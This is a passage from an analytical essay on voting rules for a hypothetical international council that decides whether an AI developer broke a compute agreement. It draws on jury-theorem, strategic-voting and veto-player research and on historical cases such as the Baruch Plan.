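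Secret ballots stop members from influencing one another's votes, but they don't solve this problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, voters' errors are also correlated when the voters share evidence, concepts or working hypotheses. Council members might share all three. They could read the same registry, hire inspectors with the same training and make the same guess about how many chip-hours a forbidden run needs.

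Partial dependence can also make a group's verdicts much less reliable. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) models voters who each copy an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise judge alone. If voters are right 80% of the time when judging alone, the majority of a large group is still almost certain to be right as long as each voter copies the leader less than 37.5% of the time (a correlation between votes of about 0.14). Above that level, most of the group will be wrong whenever the leader is. In the council, the leader could be a government briefing that is also right 80% of the time. If each member adopted its conclusion half the time, a five-vote rule would lead to wrongful findings against 8.4% of innocent developers instead of 0.5%.

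Members may not notice when their signals are correlated. Sasahara and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Fehrler, Hochleitner and Janas in which individuals and small groups often treated correlated signals as independent.

Unanimity can even be a warning sign. Gunn and colleagues consider a suspect who is 50% likely to be guilty before a police line-up. They calculate that if there is a 1% chance that the police ran the line-up so badly that most witnesses would pick the suspect regardless of guilt, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. After a certain point, each additional witness who agrees makes it more likely that the line-up was faulty. Similarly, under ancient Jewish law, the Sanhedrin, a court that tried ordinary capital cases with 23 judges, acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to condemn.

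The same thing can happen in the council. If there is a 10% chance that all seven members unknowingly depend on one source, the probability of guilt is only 41% after a unanimous vote, compared with 77% after a vote of five to two. The split vote is stronger evidence because it shows that the members didn't all copy the same source. This is a simplified case, since a shared source might convince only five members, and then the split vote would be weak evidence too.

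It would be odd for a council to acquit A because every member thinks it guilty, when the council can ask members where their evidence came from. If the vote is five to two and four of the five rely on the former employee, there are only two independent sources against A and two in its favour. These cancel out, which returns the probability to 5%. A rule that counts sources instead of members would avoid counting the former employee four times, as long as secrecy doesn't prevent members from comparing sources.

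Discussion makes the members less independent, but it can make them better judges. If the seven pooled everything they knew and drew the right conclusion from it, each would be right as often as the original majority, 96.7% of the time, and all would vote alike, so counting their votes would add no information. Discussion is rarely that efficient in practice, and Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich mention that less experienced members may defer too much to more eloquent ones. It seems best for members to record their judgements both before and after the discussion, because the first tally shows how much independent support there is and the second benefits from the shared evidence.

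None of this helps if the evidence misleads everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that even a very large group "cannot beat the facts" available to it. The problem is acute with covert breaches, because the developer is trying to make the evidence misleading. If A forged its registry well enough that each member had only a 40% chance of recognising the breach, a majority of seven would recognise it 29% of the time. Adding members or requiring a larger majority would make a missed breach even more likely. The council would do better to send inspectors than to change its voting rule.

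### When some members know more than others

The seven members won't be equally good at judging the evidence. In *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, Nitzan and Paroush (1982) studied groups whose members share a goal but differ in ability. If the two answers are equally likely and the two kinds of error are equally bad, the best rule weights each vote by the logarithm of the member's odds of being right, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). A member who is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94, compared with 1.39 at 80%, 0.41 at 60% and zero at 50%, which is no better than a coin toss.

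If guilt and innocence aren't equally likely beforehand, or the two kinds of mistake aren't equally harmful, the council needs a different weighted total to act, but each member's vote keeps the same weight. Suppose government 2 is right 95% of the time, the four rival developers 80%, and governments 1 and 3 only 60%. Government 2 and two of the developers vote against A, and everyone else votes to clear it. The motion fails three to four, but the probability that A is guilty is 31%, which is high enough for a halt. If all seven switched sides, four members would vote against A, but the probability of guilt would be only 0.6%.

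In extreme cases, one member should decide alone. If all the others were right only 60% of the time, their combined weight would be 2.43, less than government 2's 2.94, so they could never outvote it. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* sets out when this "expert rule", a simple majority, a weighted majority or a qualified majority is best.

A member may also be better at recognising guilt than innocence. With the figures assumed earlier for government 2's secret intelligence (80% and 40%), its vote against A doubles the odds that A is guilty, while its vote to clear A divides them by three. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich's version of the weights allows for such differences.

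However, the gains from weighting votes can be small. In an example from Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, two members of a five-person committee are right 65% of the time and the other three are right 80% of the time. The committee is right 90.2% of the time with the best weights and 89.0% of the time with a simple majority.

The weights are also hard to set. They require a track record, which a new council would not have, and even after several years there might be only a handful of cases in which anyone learned the truth. Small mistakes in estimating accuracy matter at the top of the scale, since a member who is right 99% of the time should have a weight of 4.60, over 50% more than one who is right 95% of the time. The members would also argue about their own ratings, and a government with a large intelligence service could present a claim to more power as a claim to more expertise. The Stanford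 Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related argument by David Estlund, who rejects rule by the competent because nobody can establish who they are beyond reasonable doubt. For a council of seven, equal votes seem the better starting point, with weights only for narrow technical questions on which members have a record.

Differences in ability also matter when the council admits new members. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan show in *Are Two Better than One?* that adding two members improves a group's majority decisions if their combined weight is greater than that of any existing member. If a council has seven voters who are each right 80% of the time, two equally able newcomers improve its decisions only if each is right more than two thirds of the time. Two newcomers at 70% raise the majority's accuracy from 96.7% to 97.0%, while two at 60% lower it to 95.9%. A council could therefore admit more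 governments for other reasons and lose little accuracy, even if they know less about AI than the founders.

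## Does a unanimity rule protect the innocent?

The calculations so far assume that every member votes as its own evidence suggests. Under that assumption, a unanimity rule is extremely safe for an innocent developer. The usual argument for unanimous verdicts in criminal trials, that one juror with doubts is enough to prevent a wrongful conviction, relies on the same assumption.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, challenged the assumption that a member with doubts will vote accordingly. They argued that a unanimity rule gives sensible, well-meaning members a reason to vote against their own evidence, and can condemn more innocent people than a simple majority would.

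### When does one vote matter?

Suppose government 3 has looked at the registry and thinks A is probably innocent. Under unanimity, its vote changes the result only if the other six members all vote against A, because a single vote to clear A defeats the motion. A vote that changes the result is *pivotal*. A member votes *strategically* if it considers only the situations in which its vote is pivotal, instead of reporting its own view.

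Government 3 can therefore reason that if its vote matters, the six others have evidence of guilt and it has the only evidence of innocence. If guilt and innocence were equally likely at the start and the others vote honestly, six pieces of evidence against A and one in its favour make the odds of guilt 4⁵ to 1, or 1,024 to 1. Government 3 should then vote against A, despite its own evidence. In a real meeting, it would probably express this reasoning as deference, asking why it should be the one to block action when everyone else is convinced, including two governments with intelligence services.

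But every other member can reason the same way. If all members voted against A regardless of their evidence, government 3 would learn nothing from six votes against A and should go back to trusting its own evidence. In the stable outcome, or equilibrium, doubters vote against A despite their doubts some of the time, just often enough that a doubter gains nothing by changing its behaviour.

### The equilibrium for seven voters

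In the simplest case, guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand and the evidence threshold is 50%. Members with evidence of guilt always vote against A, and members with evidence of innocence vote against A a fraction *s* of the time. Each member then votes against a guilty A with probability 0.8 + 0.2*s* and against an innocent A with probability 0.2 + 0.8*s*.

A doubter's own evidence puts the odds of guilt at 1 to 4. For it to be indifferent between its two options, the other six votes must bring the odds back to even, which requires

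((0.8 + 0.2*s*) / (0.2 + 0.8*s*))⁶ = 4.

The sixth root of 4 is about 1.26, and solving for *s* gives 0.68, so doubters vote against A about 68% of the time. Each member votes against a guilty A with probability 0.936 and against an innocent A with probability 0.743. Raising these probabilities to the seventh power gives the chance that all seven members vote against A in each case.

| Rule | Breaches caught | Wrongful findings against innocent developers |
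|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 96.7% | 3.3% |
| Unanimity, honest voting | 21.0% | 0.001% |
| Unanimity, strategic voting | 62.8% | 12.5% |

With strategic voting, unanimity is worse than a simple majority on both counts. An innocent A is nearly four times as likely to face a wrongful finding, and a guilty A is still much more likely to escape. (Members have no such reason to vote against their evidence under a simple majority here. A vote is pivotal only when the other six split three to three, and then the member's own evidence should decide.)

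A unanimous verdict also becomes much weaker evidence of guilt when members vote strategically. Seven honest votes against A would multiply the odds of guilt by 16,384, but seven strategic votes multiply them by about 5, hardly more than one honest vote does.

Adding members doesn't make a unanimity rule more accurate. With twelve voters, the rate of wrongful findings rises to 13.9%, and it approaches 15.7% as the group grows further, while the share of breaches caught stays at about 63%. Under a simple majority, wrongful findings and missed breaches would both fall towards zero as the group grew.

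Strategic voting is defensible in this model because it reduces wrong answers under unanimity to 25% of cases, from about 40% with honest voting. The members are compensating for a rule that demands far more agreement than they think necessary, though much of the harm falls on an innocent developer. In a second equilibrium, everyone always votes to clear A, so the council never finds a breach. No member has a reason to deviate, because no single vote can change the result.

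### Does this happen at the council's own thresholds?

The council's figures were a 5% prior and thresholds of 10% for a halt and 75% for exclusion, rather than the more convenient even prior and 50% threshold. With these figures, the same method gives quite different answers for the two measures.

| Measure and rule | Doubters who vote against A | Breaches caught | Wrongful decisions against innocent developers |
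|---|---|---|---|
| Halt, four votes | 0% | 96.7% | 3.3% |
| Halt, unanimity | 55% | 51% | 4.3% |
| Exclusion, five votes | 0% | 85.2% | 0.5% |
| Exclusion, unanimity | 17% | 28% | 0.05% |

For a halt, unanimity again leads to more wrongful decisions and more missed breaches. For exclusion, it does protect the innocent, producing a tenth as many wrongful decisions as the five-vote rule. A member with doubts knows that exclusion needs strong evidence, so it votes with the others less often. But under unanimity the council also misses nearly three quarters of breaches, which raises the average loss per case to 0.37, compared with 0.21 under the five-vote rule.

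Members have no reason to vote strategically under the four-vote and five-vote rules because those rules match the evidence thresholds. Suppose four of the other six members have voted to exclude A and two against. Government 3's own evidence then determines whether the total is five to two, which justifies exclusion, or four to three, which doesn't, so its honest vote is also its best vote. Unanimity would have this property only if the evidence threshold were above about 98%, which means a wrongful exclusion would have to be at least 54 times as bad as a missed breach. Some people do weigh the two errors that way for criminal punishment, but it's hard to see why anyone would for a two-week halt.

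### Leaving the case open, or talking first

Real juries differ from this model in at least two ways. A jury that can't agree produces a mistrial rather than an acquittal, and the prosecution can usually try again. Jurors also communicate before they vote. Coughlan added each feature to the model in turn in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997 working paper, published in a journal in 2000). With either one, he identified general conditions under which honest voting is an equilibrium, and found that unanimity then leads to fewer errors than any other rule.

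The possibility of a mistrial changes the reasoning because one vote can now change the outcome in two situations. If all six others vote against A, a seventh vote against it produces a finding instead of a mistrial. If all six vote to clear A, a vote against it produces a mistrial instead of an acquittal. When a member has evidence of innocence, the prior is even and everyone else votes honestly, there is a 5% chance that all six others have evidence of guilt and a 21% chance that all six have evidence of innocence. If wrongly preventing an acquittal is about as bad as wrongly preventing a finding, this member does better by voting to clear A, as the evidence suggests.

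The council could copy this by requiring unanimity both for a finding against A and for clearing it, and leaving the case open otherwise. But seven independent members who are each right 80% of the time would disagree in 79% of cases. Courts can call a new jury, and at that rate would need nearly five juries on average to reach a verdict. The council would have to send inspectors for new evidence and ask the same members again. If A may continue its run while the case is open, an open case is worth almost as much to a guilty A as an acquittal, so a doubter who sees this faces the original problem again.

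Communication before the vote seems a more practical remedy. Members could hold a straw poll, a non-binding vote in which each reports whether its evidence suggests guilt. If they all have the same evidence threshold, nobody gains by lying, since everyone wants the group to make the decision that the combined evidence supports. With an even prior, a straw poll of four to three against A implies an 80% chance of guilt, so all seven members vote against A in the binding vote. Unanimity then gives the same results as a simple majority. The two-step vote suggested earlier for the council would therefore remove most of the problem under any rule, as long as the members want the same thing.

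### Why a veto can spoil the discussion

The council's members often won't want the same thing. Their thresholds for a halt could be anywhere from 3% to 50%, depending on what they stand to lose. In *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules*, Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2005) examined whether members with different thresholds would still tell one another the truth.

In one example, three jurors each hold one piece of evidence and take a straw poll before voting. Two are cautious and will convict only if all three pieces point to guilt, while the third will convict if at least one does. Suppose the third juror's evidence points to innocence. Under unanimity, that juror's report in the straw poll matters only if both cautious jurors have evidence of guilt, and in that case the third juror wants a conviction. The third juror therefore falsely reports evidence of guilt, and the cautious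 jurors convict a defendant they would have acquitted if they had known the truth.

The same thing could happen in the council. Suppose rival B would halt A if the chance of guilt were at least 3%, government 1 would require at least 40%, and B's own evidence points to innocence. The other six members report four pieces of evidence against A and two in its favour. If B reports honestly, the total is four to three, which implies a 17% chance of guilt. B would still want a halt, but government 1 would block it. If B lies, the total becomes five to two, the chance of guilt appears to be 77%, and government 1 agrees to the halt.

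B's lie could backfire under a four-vote rule. Suppose the other six had split three to three. The true probability is then 1.3%, too low even for B to want a halt, but B's lie makes the total look like four to three. Four other members with low thresholds could then vote to halt A against B's wishes. This risk gives B a reason to be honest. Unanimity removes that reason, because B can lie and still vote against the halt.

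Whether the risk is large enough depends on what B knows about the others. Coughlan shows that if all members know one another's thresholds, and those thresholds differ in a way that matters, no voting rule can guarantee full honesty. Austen-Smith and Feddersen show that uncertainty about the thresholds can restore honesty under a majority rule. For their jury, with evidence that is right 80% of the time, the formula implies that a less cautious juror does best by being honest if the chance that any other juror is cautious is below about 64%. By the same reasoning, a cautious juror will be honest if that chance is above about 36%. Between those figures, everyone tells the truth under a majority rule. Under unanimity, full honesty requires common knowledge that all members would agree once they had shared their evidence.

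This argument counts against unanimity, but it supports majority rule less strongly in the council than in a jury. Jurors are strangers, whereas everyone knows which companies compete with A and which government's economy depends on it. Austen-Smith and Feddersen conclude that asking members to declare their biases before a debate makes full sharing of information harder, but a council would presumably want members to declare conflicts of interest. Giving up those declarations because of a model seems unwise, especially when the most important interests are public anyway.

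Evidence that others can check is a better solution. In the model, members can't verify each other's reports in the straw poll, but Mathis (2011) extended it to members who can provide verifiable evidence. If B must show the inspection record behind its claim, it can't make the claim up. It could still hide a record that favours A, but other members who know that B carried out an inspection can ask for the result. Unanimity may help, because a cautious member can show everything it has against A and still block a decision that it thinks is premature. This doesn't work for intelligence that a government refuses to share.

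### What people do in experiments

Voting as the theory predicts is difficult, because voters have to imagine a rare situation, work out what it would imply about everyone else's evidence, and then vote against their own. Experiments suggest that many people do something like this.

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, gave groups a decision like a jury's. They varied group size (three or six), the votes needed to convict (a majority or all) and whether members could deliberate through a straw poll before voting. Under unanimity, a large fraction of subjects whose private information pointed to innocence voted for the equivalent of conviction, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted. The predictions fit individual votes better than they fit group decisions.

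Such a gap isn't surprising, because under unanimity a small difference in individual behaviour has a large effect on the result. In the seven-member example with an even prior, doubters should give way 68% of the time, which leads to wrongful findings in 12.5% of innocent cases. If they give way only half the time, the figure is 2.8%, slightly better than the simple majority's 3.3%, though the council would still miss over half of all breaches. An experiment can therefore confirm that people vote strategically without settling whether unanimity harms the innocent.

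Subjects in such experiments usually know exactly how accurate their information is, but no member of the council would. *Jury Voting without Objective Probability* (Li and Suzuki, 2015) compared majority and unanimity rules without telling subjects how accurate their information was. The results suggest that voters can still behave strategically, which makes it harder to dismiss the effect as a product of giving subjects those numbers.

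Free discussion appears to matter more than the voting rule. *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (Goeree and Yariv, 2011) compared simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity, in groups with common interests and in groups with conflicting ones. When subjects couldn't talk, the three rules produced clearly different outcomes, in the direction theory predicts. When they could talk, the differences shrank and decisions improved under all three rules. Subjects mostly revealed their private information, even though in theory some of them had reasons to lie.

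This may not apply well to a council of states and companies. Subjects in experiments like these are typically students playing for small sums, and they may be honest because lying to strangers for a few dollars feels wrong or isn't worth the effort. A company that could gain months on a competitor has a much stronger reason to distort its report, and a government has staff who can work out when distorting its report would help. But council members meet repeatedly and may need one another's trust in the next case, which gives them a reason for honesty that a one-hour experiment lacks. They would also have to explain their votes. A government that voted against A after its own inspectors had cleared A might struggle to defend that vote if the inspectors' report became public.

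The experiments make it likely that, under unanimity, some council members would vote for a halt despite their doubts, and that discussion would reduce the damage, but they don't establish whether the rate of wrongful halts would be 1% or 12%. Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, quotes Feddersen as saying that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought", and Feddersen's later work with Austen-Smith gives a reason for that. But Goeree and Yariv's subjects were fairly honest in discussions under unanimity.

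### When the protection is real

Unanimity is most likely to protect an innocent A when the proposed sanction is lasting, because members then want very strong evidence and have little reason to give way. It also protects A better if members can leave the case open without letting A finish a forbidden run, and if they record what their own evidence shows before they learn how the others intend to vote. A member that has written down its doubts can't easily drop them just because it is the last holdout.

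It is doubtful that a unanimity rule protects an innocent developer from a provisional halt. The members would be willing to act on a 10% chance of guilt, but unanimity requires far more agreement than that threshold warrants, and a deadline puts pressure on anyone still undecided. If the members also can't discuss the evidence properly, a unanimous vote may mean only that nobody wanted to be the one who blocked the halt. If A is innocent, it would be safer under a four-vote rule with members voting honestly.

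If one member would vote to clear A whatever the facts, a unanimity rule protects A completely, whether A is innocent or guilty.

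## When does a veto stop the body from acting at all?

A unanimity rule can stop a council from acting even if no member is determined to protect A. If all seven members accept that A broke the agreement, and each is very likely to consent to a halt, the council can still fail to order one about half the time.

### The arithmetic of consent

Suppose a halt is justified and each of the seven voters independently consents to it with probability 0.9. The remaining 10% covers other reasons a member might not vote yes, such as a minister's worry about jobs or a lawyer's wish for another week. The halt then passes with probability 0.9⁷, or 48%, if all seven must consent, and with probability 0.124 + 0.372 + 0.478, or 97%, if five votes are enough, where the three terms are the probabilities of exactly five, six and seven consents.

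| Votes required | Members needed to block | Passes if each consents 90% of the time | Passes if each consents 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 4 | 99.7% | 99.98% |
| 5 of 7 | 3 | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| 6 of 7 | 2 | 85.0% | 95.6% |
| 7 of 7 | 1 | 47.8% | 69.8% |

If seven members vote independently, each would have to consent 98.5% of the time for a unanimous halt to pass 90% of the time. Unanimity becomes harder to reach as the body grows. If each member consents to a justified measure 90% of the time, it passes 21% of the time with 15 voters and 1.5% with 40.

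Holding separate votes also makes it harder for the body to act. If the inspection, the finding and the halt each need unanimity, and the votes are independent, a justified case passes all three 11% of the time, compared with 92% under a five-vote rule. A member that consents once will probably consent again, so the rate under unanimity should be between 11% and 48%.

If all seven members decided based on the same considerations, they would all consent or all refuse, and the halt would pass under a unanimity rule 90% of the time. But under unanimity, the outcome depends far more on the least willing member than on the average one. Suppose six members consent 98% of the time and the seventh, a government whose economy depends on A, consents 20% of the time. The average consent rate is still 87%, but the halt passes only 18% of the time under unanimity, compared with more than 99% under a five-vote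 rule.

Consensus is a little easier to reach because a reluctant member may stay silent rather than formally object. If half of the reluctant members stay silent, the halt passes 0.95⁷, or about 70%, of the time.

The council could also give vetoes to only some members. A halt that needs five of seven votes passes 89% of the time if one government has a veto, 80% if two do, and 73% if all three do. Even without formal vetoes, three governments that always vote together can block anything under a five-vote rule.

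### Why distance matters as well as numbers

The political scientist George Tsebelis called a member whose agreement is necessary for a change a *veto player*. Veto players accept a change only if they prefer the result to the existing situation, and a change is possible only if every veto player accepts it. Adding a veto player can therefore shrink the set of possible changes or leave it the same, but cannot enlarge it.

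Suppose the members are deciding how long to halt A. Each has a preferred length and will accept anything up to twice that length, because any such halt is at least as close to its preference as no halt. Six members prefer halts of eight, six, four, four, three and two weeks, and the seventh prefers half a week. Under unanimity, the longest possible halt is one week, which is too short for a check that takes two weeks. Under a five-vote rule, the council could agree on up to six weeks.

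Suppose another government joins and also gets a veto. If it prefers a five-week halt, nothing changes, because it would accept any halt the others would all accept. If it prefers a two-day halt, the limit falls to four days. If it prefers no halt, the council can't order one.

The number of members with a veto doesn't by itself predict whether a body will be paralysed. The OECD, a group of 38 developed countries, normally requires unanimity but can set policy quickly because its members mostly agree, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal literature review. Only five members of the UN Security Council have vetoes, yet vetoes have blocked action over Syria and North Korea.

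A veto also protects whatever happens by default. It helps A if A's run continues until the council stops it, but it can keep A idle if a halt stays in force until the council lifts it.

### Selling the last vote

A member may block a measure it supports in order to get something for its vote. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argue in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962, chapter "A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions") that under unanimity, everyone else needs each voter's consent. Each voter can therefore try to obtain the entire benefit of the agreement in return for consenting, and the most stubborn voters gain the most.

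Government 3 might agree that a halt is worthwhile and still refuse to vote for it until A's rivals promise to build a data centre on its territory. If each of the seven members demanded a fifth of the halt's benefit, their demands would add up to 1.4 times that benefit, and there would be no deal.

Under a five-vote rule, the others can usually pass the halt without government 3. If each member is willing to vote for the halt with probability 0.9, at least six are willing in 85% of cases, so no single one of them can block it. In another 12%, exactly five are willing, and any one of them can again block the halt. A qualified majority therefore reduces hold-outs but doesn't eliminate them, especially if two members would always side with A.

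In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock describe some American towns where 20% of the nearby property owners could block an exception to the zoning rules. A developer therefore needed the consent of the other 80%, which Buchanan and Tullock expected to be much easier to obtain than everyone's. If everyone had to consent, one stubborn owner could demand the whole value of the project. With the 80% rule, that owner had to worry that too few neighbours would join the protest, and so had a reason to accept reasonable compensation.

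They also thought that rational bargainers would eventually agree, because the gains remain available until they do (though the bargaining might not be worth the effort). A provisional halt differs from most bargains because a forbidden run could finish within 50 days, while the members are still haggling, leaving nothing to halt. The member that would suffer least from a breach can wait longest, so it can demand the most in return for its vote.

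A member may use its veto to get something other than changes to the measure it is blocking. *Balancing design objectives* (Blake and Payton, 2015) describes how Turkey blocked NATO's planning for the 2011 air campaign over Libya. France wanted political control of the campaign to stay outside NATO, while Turkey wanted it inside, where the consensus rule would let Turkey restrain France. Turkey therefore blocked the plans partly to get a say over later ones.

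Other members have sometimes found ways around a hold-out. Intelsat, founded in 1964 to run a global satellite communications system, gave the United States more than half of the votes. According to Forethought, if the members couldn't agree unanimously, important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5% of the total, which required some European support. After 60 days, the extra share for budgets, contracts and launches fell to 8.5%, which the United States could get without any European votes, so the Europeans could only delay these decisions. The example council could copy this rule, but with a much shorter period, because the forbidden run would take less than 60 days.

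A more drastic method is to leave the body. When some members of GATT, the older trade agreement, resisted new commitments, the major trading powers withdrew and signed a new treaty that created the World Trade Organization. Any country that wanted to keep its trade benefits with those powers had to join, and some complained that they had been coerced. Governments that wanted to halt A could also act together outside the council, but only if they controlled enough of A's chips, customers or data centres.

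### What each extra vote costs

Buchanan and Tullock compared two kinds of loss that a person should consider when choosing a voting rule, before knowing which decisions will come up. The first is the expected harm from decisions that others make against that person's wishes. It falls as more votes are required and reaches zero under unanimity. The second is the time and effort of reaching a decision, plus the value of agreements that the group never reaches. It rises with the number of votes required, very steeply near unanimity. In the council, a breach that goes unanswered because of a veto counts as this second kind of loss. The best rule is the one with the lowest total loss, which may be one that includes a veto.

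The figures below are invented. In each sum, the first number is the cost of reaching a decision and the second is the expected cost of being outvoted.

| Votes required | Provisional halt | Exclusion | Permanent seizure of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 12 = 13 | 1 + 60 = 61 |
| 5 of 7 | 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 | 2 + 5 = 7 | 2 + 40 = 42 |
| 6 of 7 | 5 + 0.8 = 5.8 | 5 + 3 = 8 | 5 + 15 = 20 |
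| 7 of 7 | 14 + 0 = 14 | 14 + 0 = 14 | 14 + 0 = 14 |

Four votes are best for the halt and five for exclusion. The earlier calculations gave the same numbers, but by reasoning about evidence rather than bargaining. Unanimity is best for the seizure of chips. Buchanan and Tullock made the same exception for decisions that take away established property rights, where they thought a rational person might prefer no collective action to a rule much looser than unanimity. They add in *The Rule of Unanimity* that a rational person would want unanimity for everything if reaching a decision took no time or effort.

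This argument doesn't fully apply to the council, because unanimity removes the risk of being outvoted only for members that vote, and the accused developer doesn't. The other seven members can still all vote against A, so unanimity protects A only if at least one of them is willing to block action against it. A veto is therefore worth more to a government, which votes in every case, than to a developer that fears an accusation.

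Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, apply a similar trade-off, between decision costs and exploitation costs, to bodies of states. In a passage that Forethought quotes, they point out that a higher supermajority threshold raises decision costs, because more states must agree, and lowers exploitation costs, because the majority can outvote fewer states. They find every major voting system unsatisfactory in some way, and attribute this more to the difficulty of designing a good system than to the great powers.

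Posner and Sykes suggest quadratic voting, in which a member spends credits equal to the square of the number of votes it casts, so one vote takes one credit, two take four and three take nine. A government with a lot to lose from a halt could cast extra votes without having a veto. Posner and Sykes admit that the system may be too unusual for anyone to adopt soon. It also seems poorly suited to deciding whether A broke the rules, since how much a member cares about A is little evidence either way.

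Buchanan and Tullock observe that people who fear one another will insist on something close to unanimity, but also find it the hardest rule to operate. A council of commercial rivals and governments with competing security interests is such a group. They recommend that such groups decide fewer things collectively. For the council, that might mean authority over one measurable limit, such as the size of training runs, rather than AI safety in general.

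### The case for a veto

The best argument for a veto is that the body may not exist without one. Blake and Payton describe how Australia, the only developed country among the International Bauxite Association's founders, secured unanimity voting because it didn't want the others to outvote it. The permanent members of the Security Council insisted on their vetoes. The United States stayed out of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, after failing to get votes weighted in its favour. *Optimal Voting Rules for International Organizations* (Caro-Burnett, 2020) finds cases in which the best rule that members would keep to distributes power much as the Security Council does.

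A veto may also just formalize power that a member already has. If only government 1 can compel A to stop, a six-to-one vote for a halt achieves little if government 1 votes against it. With a formal veto, the other members at least know beforehand whose agreement they need. They also avoid issuing an order that A ignores, which would make the council's next order less credible.

Another argument for unanimity is that, as Blake and Payton explain, unanimous decisions are largely self-enforcing, because a state that didn't intend to comply would have blocked them. This matters most where nobody can force members to comply, as is usual between states. In the council, the argument applies to the governments that carry out a halt, but not to A, which never consented to the halt.

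If each of the seven members independently has a 90% chance of consenting to a justified halt, a unanimity rule passes it 48% of the time and a five-vote rule 97% of the time. Unanimity would therefore stop more forbidden runs only if members obeyed its orders more than twice as often. Even if everyone obeyed every unanimous order, the five-vote rule would stop more runs as long as members carried out more than about 49% of its orders. Compliance could fall below that level, because an order may fail completely if the two dissenters in a five-to-two vote control A's data centres.

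The same ratio applies to joining. If councils with and without a veto would be obeyed equally well, abolishing the veto is worthwhile unless it cuts the chance that the council forms by more than about half. Whether to keep the veto therefore depends largely on what the most powerful members would do without one, a choice that a great power has faced before.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would control dangerous atomic activities and inspect for secret ones. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the system was working. Baruch insisted that punishment for violators be certain and that no state be able to veto it. Otherwise, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could build bombs in secret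 and block the response when inspectors caught it.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, responded within days by proposing an agreement to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, with each state punishing violations under its own laws. He rejected any weakening of the veto. The Soviet government also objected that the inspections would interfere in its economy, and that the United States would keep its bombs while other countries opened themselves to inspection.

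The Soviet Union had a real reason to object to majority voting. Most members of the commission were friendly to the United States, and at the end of 1946 it approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Without a veto, the Soviet Union could expect to lose any important vote. But it was also working secretly on its own bomb, which it tested in 1949, so it had the motive Baruch worried about, to use a veto to protect a violator. A veto would have protected the Soviet Union from unfair treatment by a hostile majority, but it would also have let it escape punishment for a real violation.

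Baruch could not remove the veto without Soviet consent, because a new agreement binds only the states that accept it. In 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution that approved the commission's proposals. Baruch was probably right that the punishment clause would have been worthless if a violator could veto its own punishment, but his plan for punishment without a veto never came into force.

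The dispute over the veto does not fully explain why the plan failed. The two governments also disagreed about who would own atomic facilities and whether disarmament or inspection should come first, and by then they had little trust in each other. Dean Acheson, who had chaired the committee behind an earlier American version without the punishment clause, thought Moscow would take the clause as a threat of war. Punishing a great power might well have led to war under any voting rule.

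In late 1946 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, left some room for compromise by saying that the Security Council veto would not apply to inspectors' everyday work. If some members could veto punishments but none could veto inspections, a Soviet violator could still have escaped sanctions, but other governments would have learned of the violation and could have responded themselves. This suggests that members of the example council should give up the veto over investigations first. A powerful member loses least by giving up this veto, and without an investigation the others may never have anything to vote on.

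### Which organisations choose unanimity?

Blake and Payton collected the founding voting rules of 266 intergovernmental organisations created between 1944 and 2005. About 45% used majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted voting. Small organisations were much more likely to choose unanimity. In the model fitted to the data, the probability of unanimity is around 50% for an organisation with five founders, 25% with 15 and close to zero with more than 40. A focus on international security raises the probability by 48 percentage points.

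The example council is small and deals with something close to security, so governments would probably ask for unanimity if they followed the usual pattern. However, the data show which rule founders chose, not how well it worked. They also cover only the rule for ordinary decisions in each organisation's highest body, so an organisation in the unanimity group may still order inspections by majority vote.

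There is less evidence about results. For *Who performs better?* (2022), Panke, Polat and Hohlstein asked about 1,000 delegates from around 50 international organisations to rate the organisations they worked in. According to Forethought's summary, delegates gave lower ratings for problem-solving where decisions required consensus. The bargaining theory predicts this, but the difference may partly reflect the problems themselves. If states insist on consensus for the subjects they find most sensitive, as Blake and Payton's data suggest, organisations that handle those subjects would look less effective under any rule. Delegates also gave higher ratings where members deliberated more and where the secretariat, the permanent staff, had more autonomy, both of which a council could have even if it can't avoid a veto.

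Organisations can also combine consensus with a vote. The World Trade Organization's normal rule is to seek consensus and fall back on a majority vote if that fails. Blake and Payton note that formal votes are rare in some organisations, but the voting rule still shapes negotiations because everyone knows who would win. At the International Monetary Fund, a consensus usually means that the directors in favour already have enough votes. A member that knows it would lose a vote can demand little in return for its agreement, so the council might get most of the benefits of discussion by seeking consensus for a few days, then holding a vote that no single member can block.

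## Should the accused, its rivals and its home government vote?

Who holds the votes matters even under a rule that no single member can block. Developer A would always vote to clear itself, its four rivals might profit from a halt, and its home government might lose jobs and tax revenue. The calculations so far left A out and mostly treated the other seven members as unbiased.

### The accused

If A voted on its own case, the council would have eight voters, and a two-thirds rule would require six votes, all from the other seven members. If each of those seven is right 80% of the time, they would catch 58% of breaches, compared with 85% if A didn't vote and only five votes were needed. Under unanimity, A could veto every finding against itself. A should still take part in the discussion, since it knows more about its own chips than anyone else.

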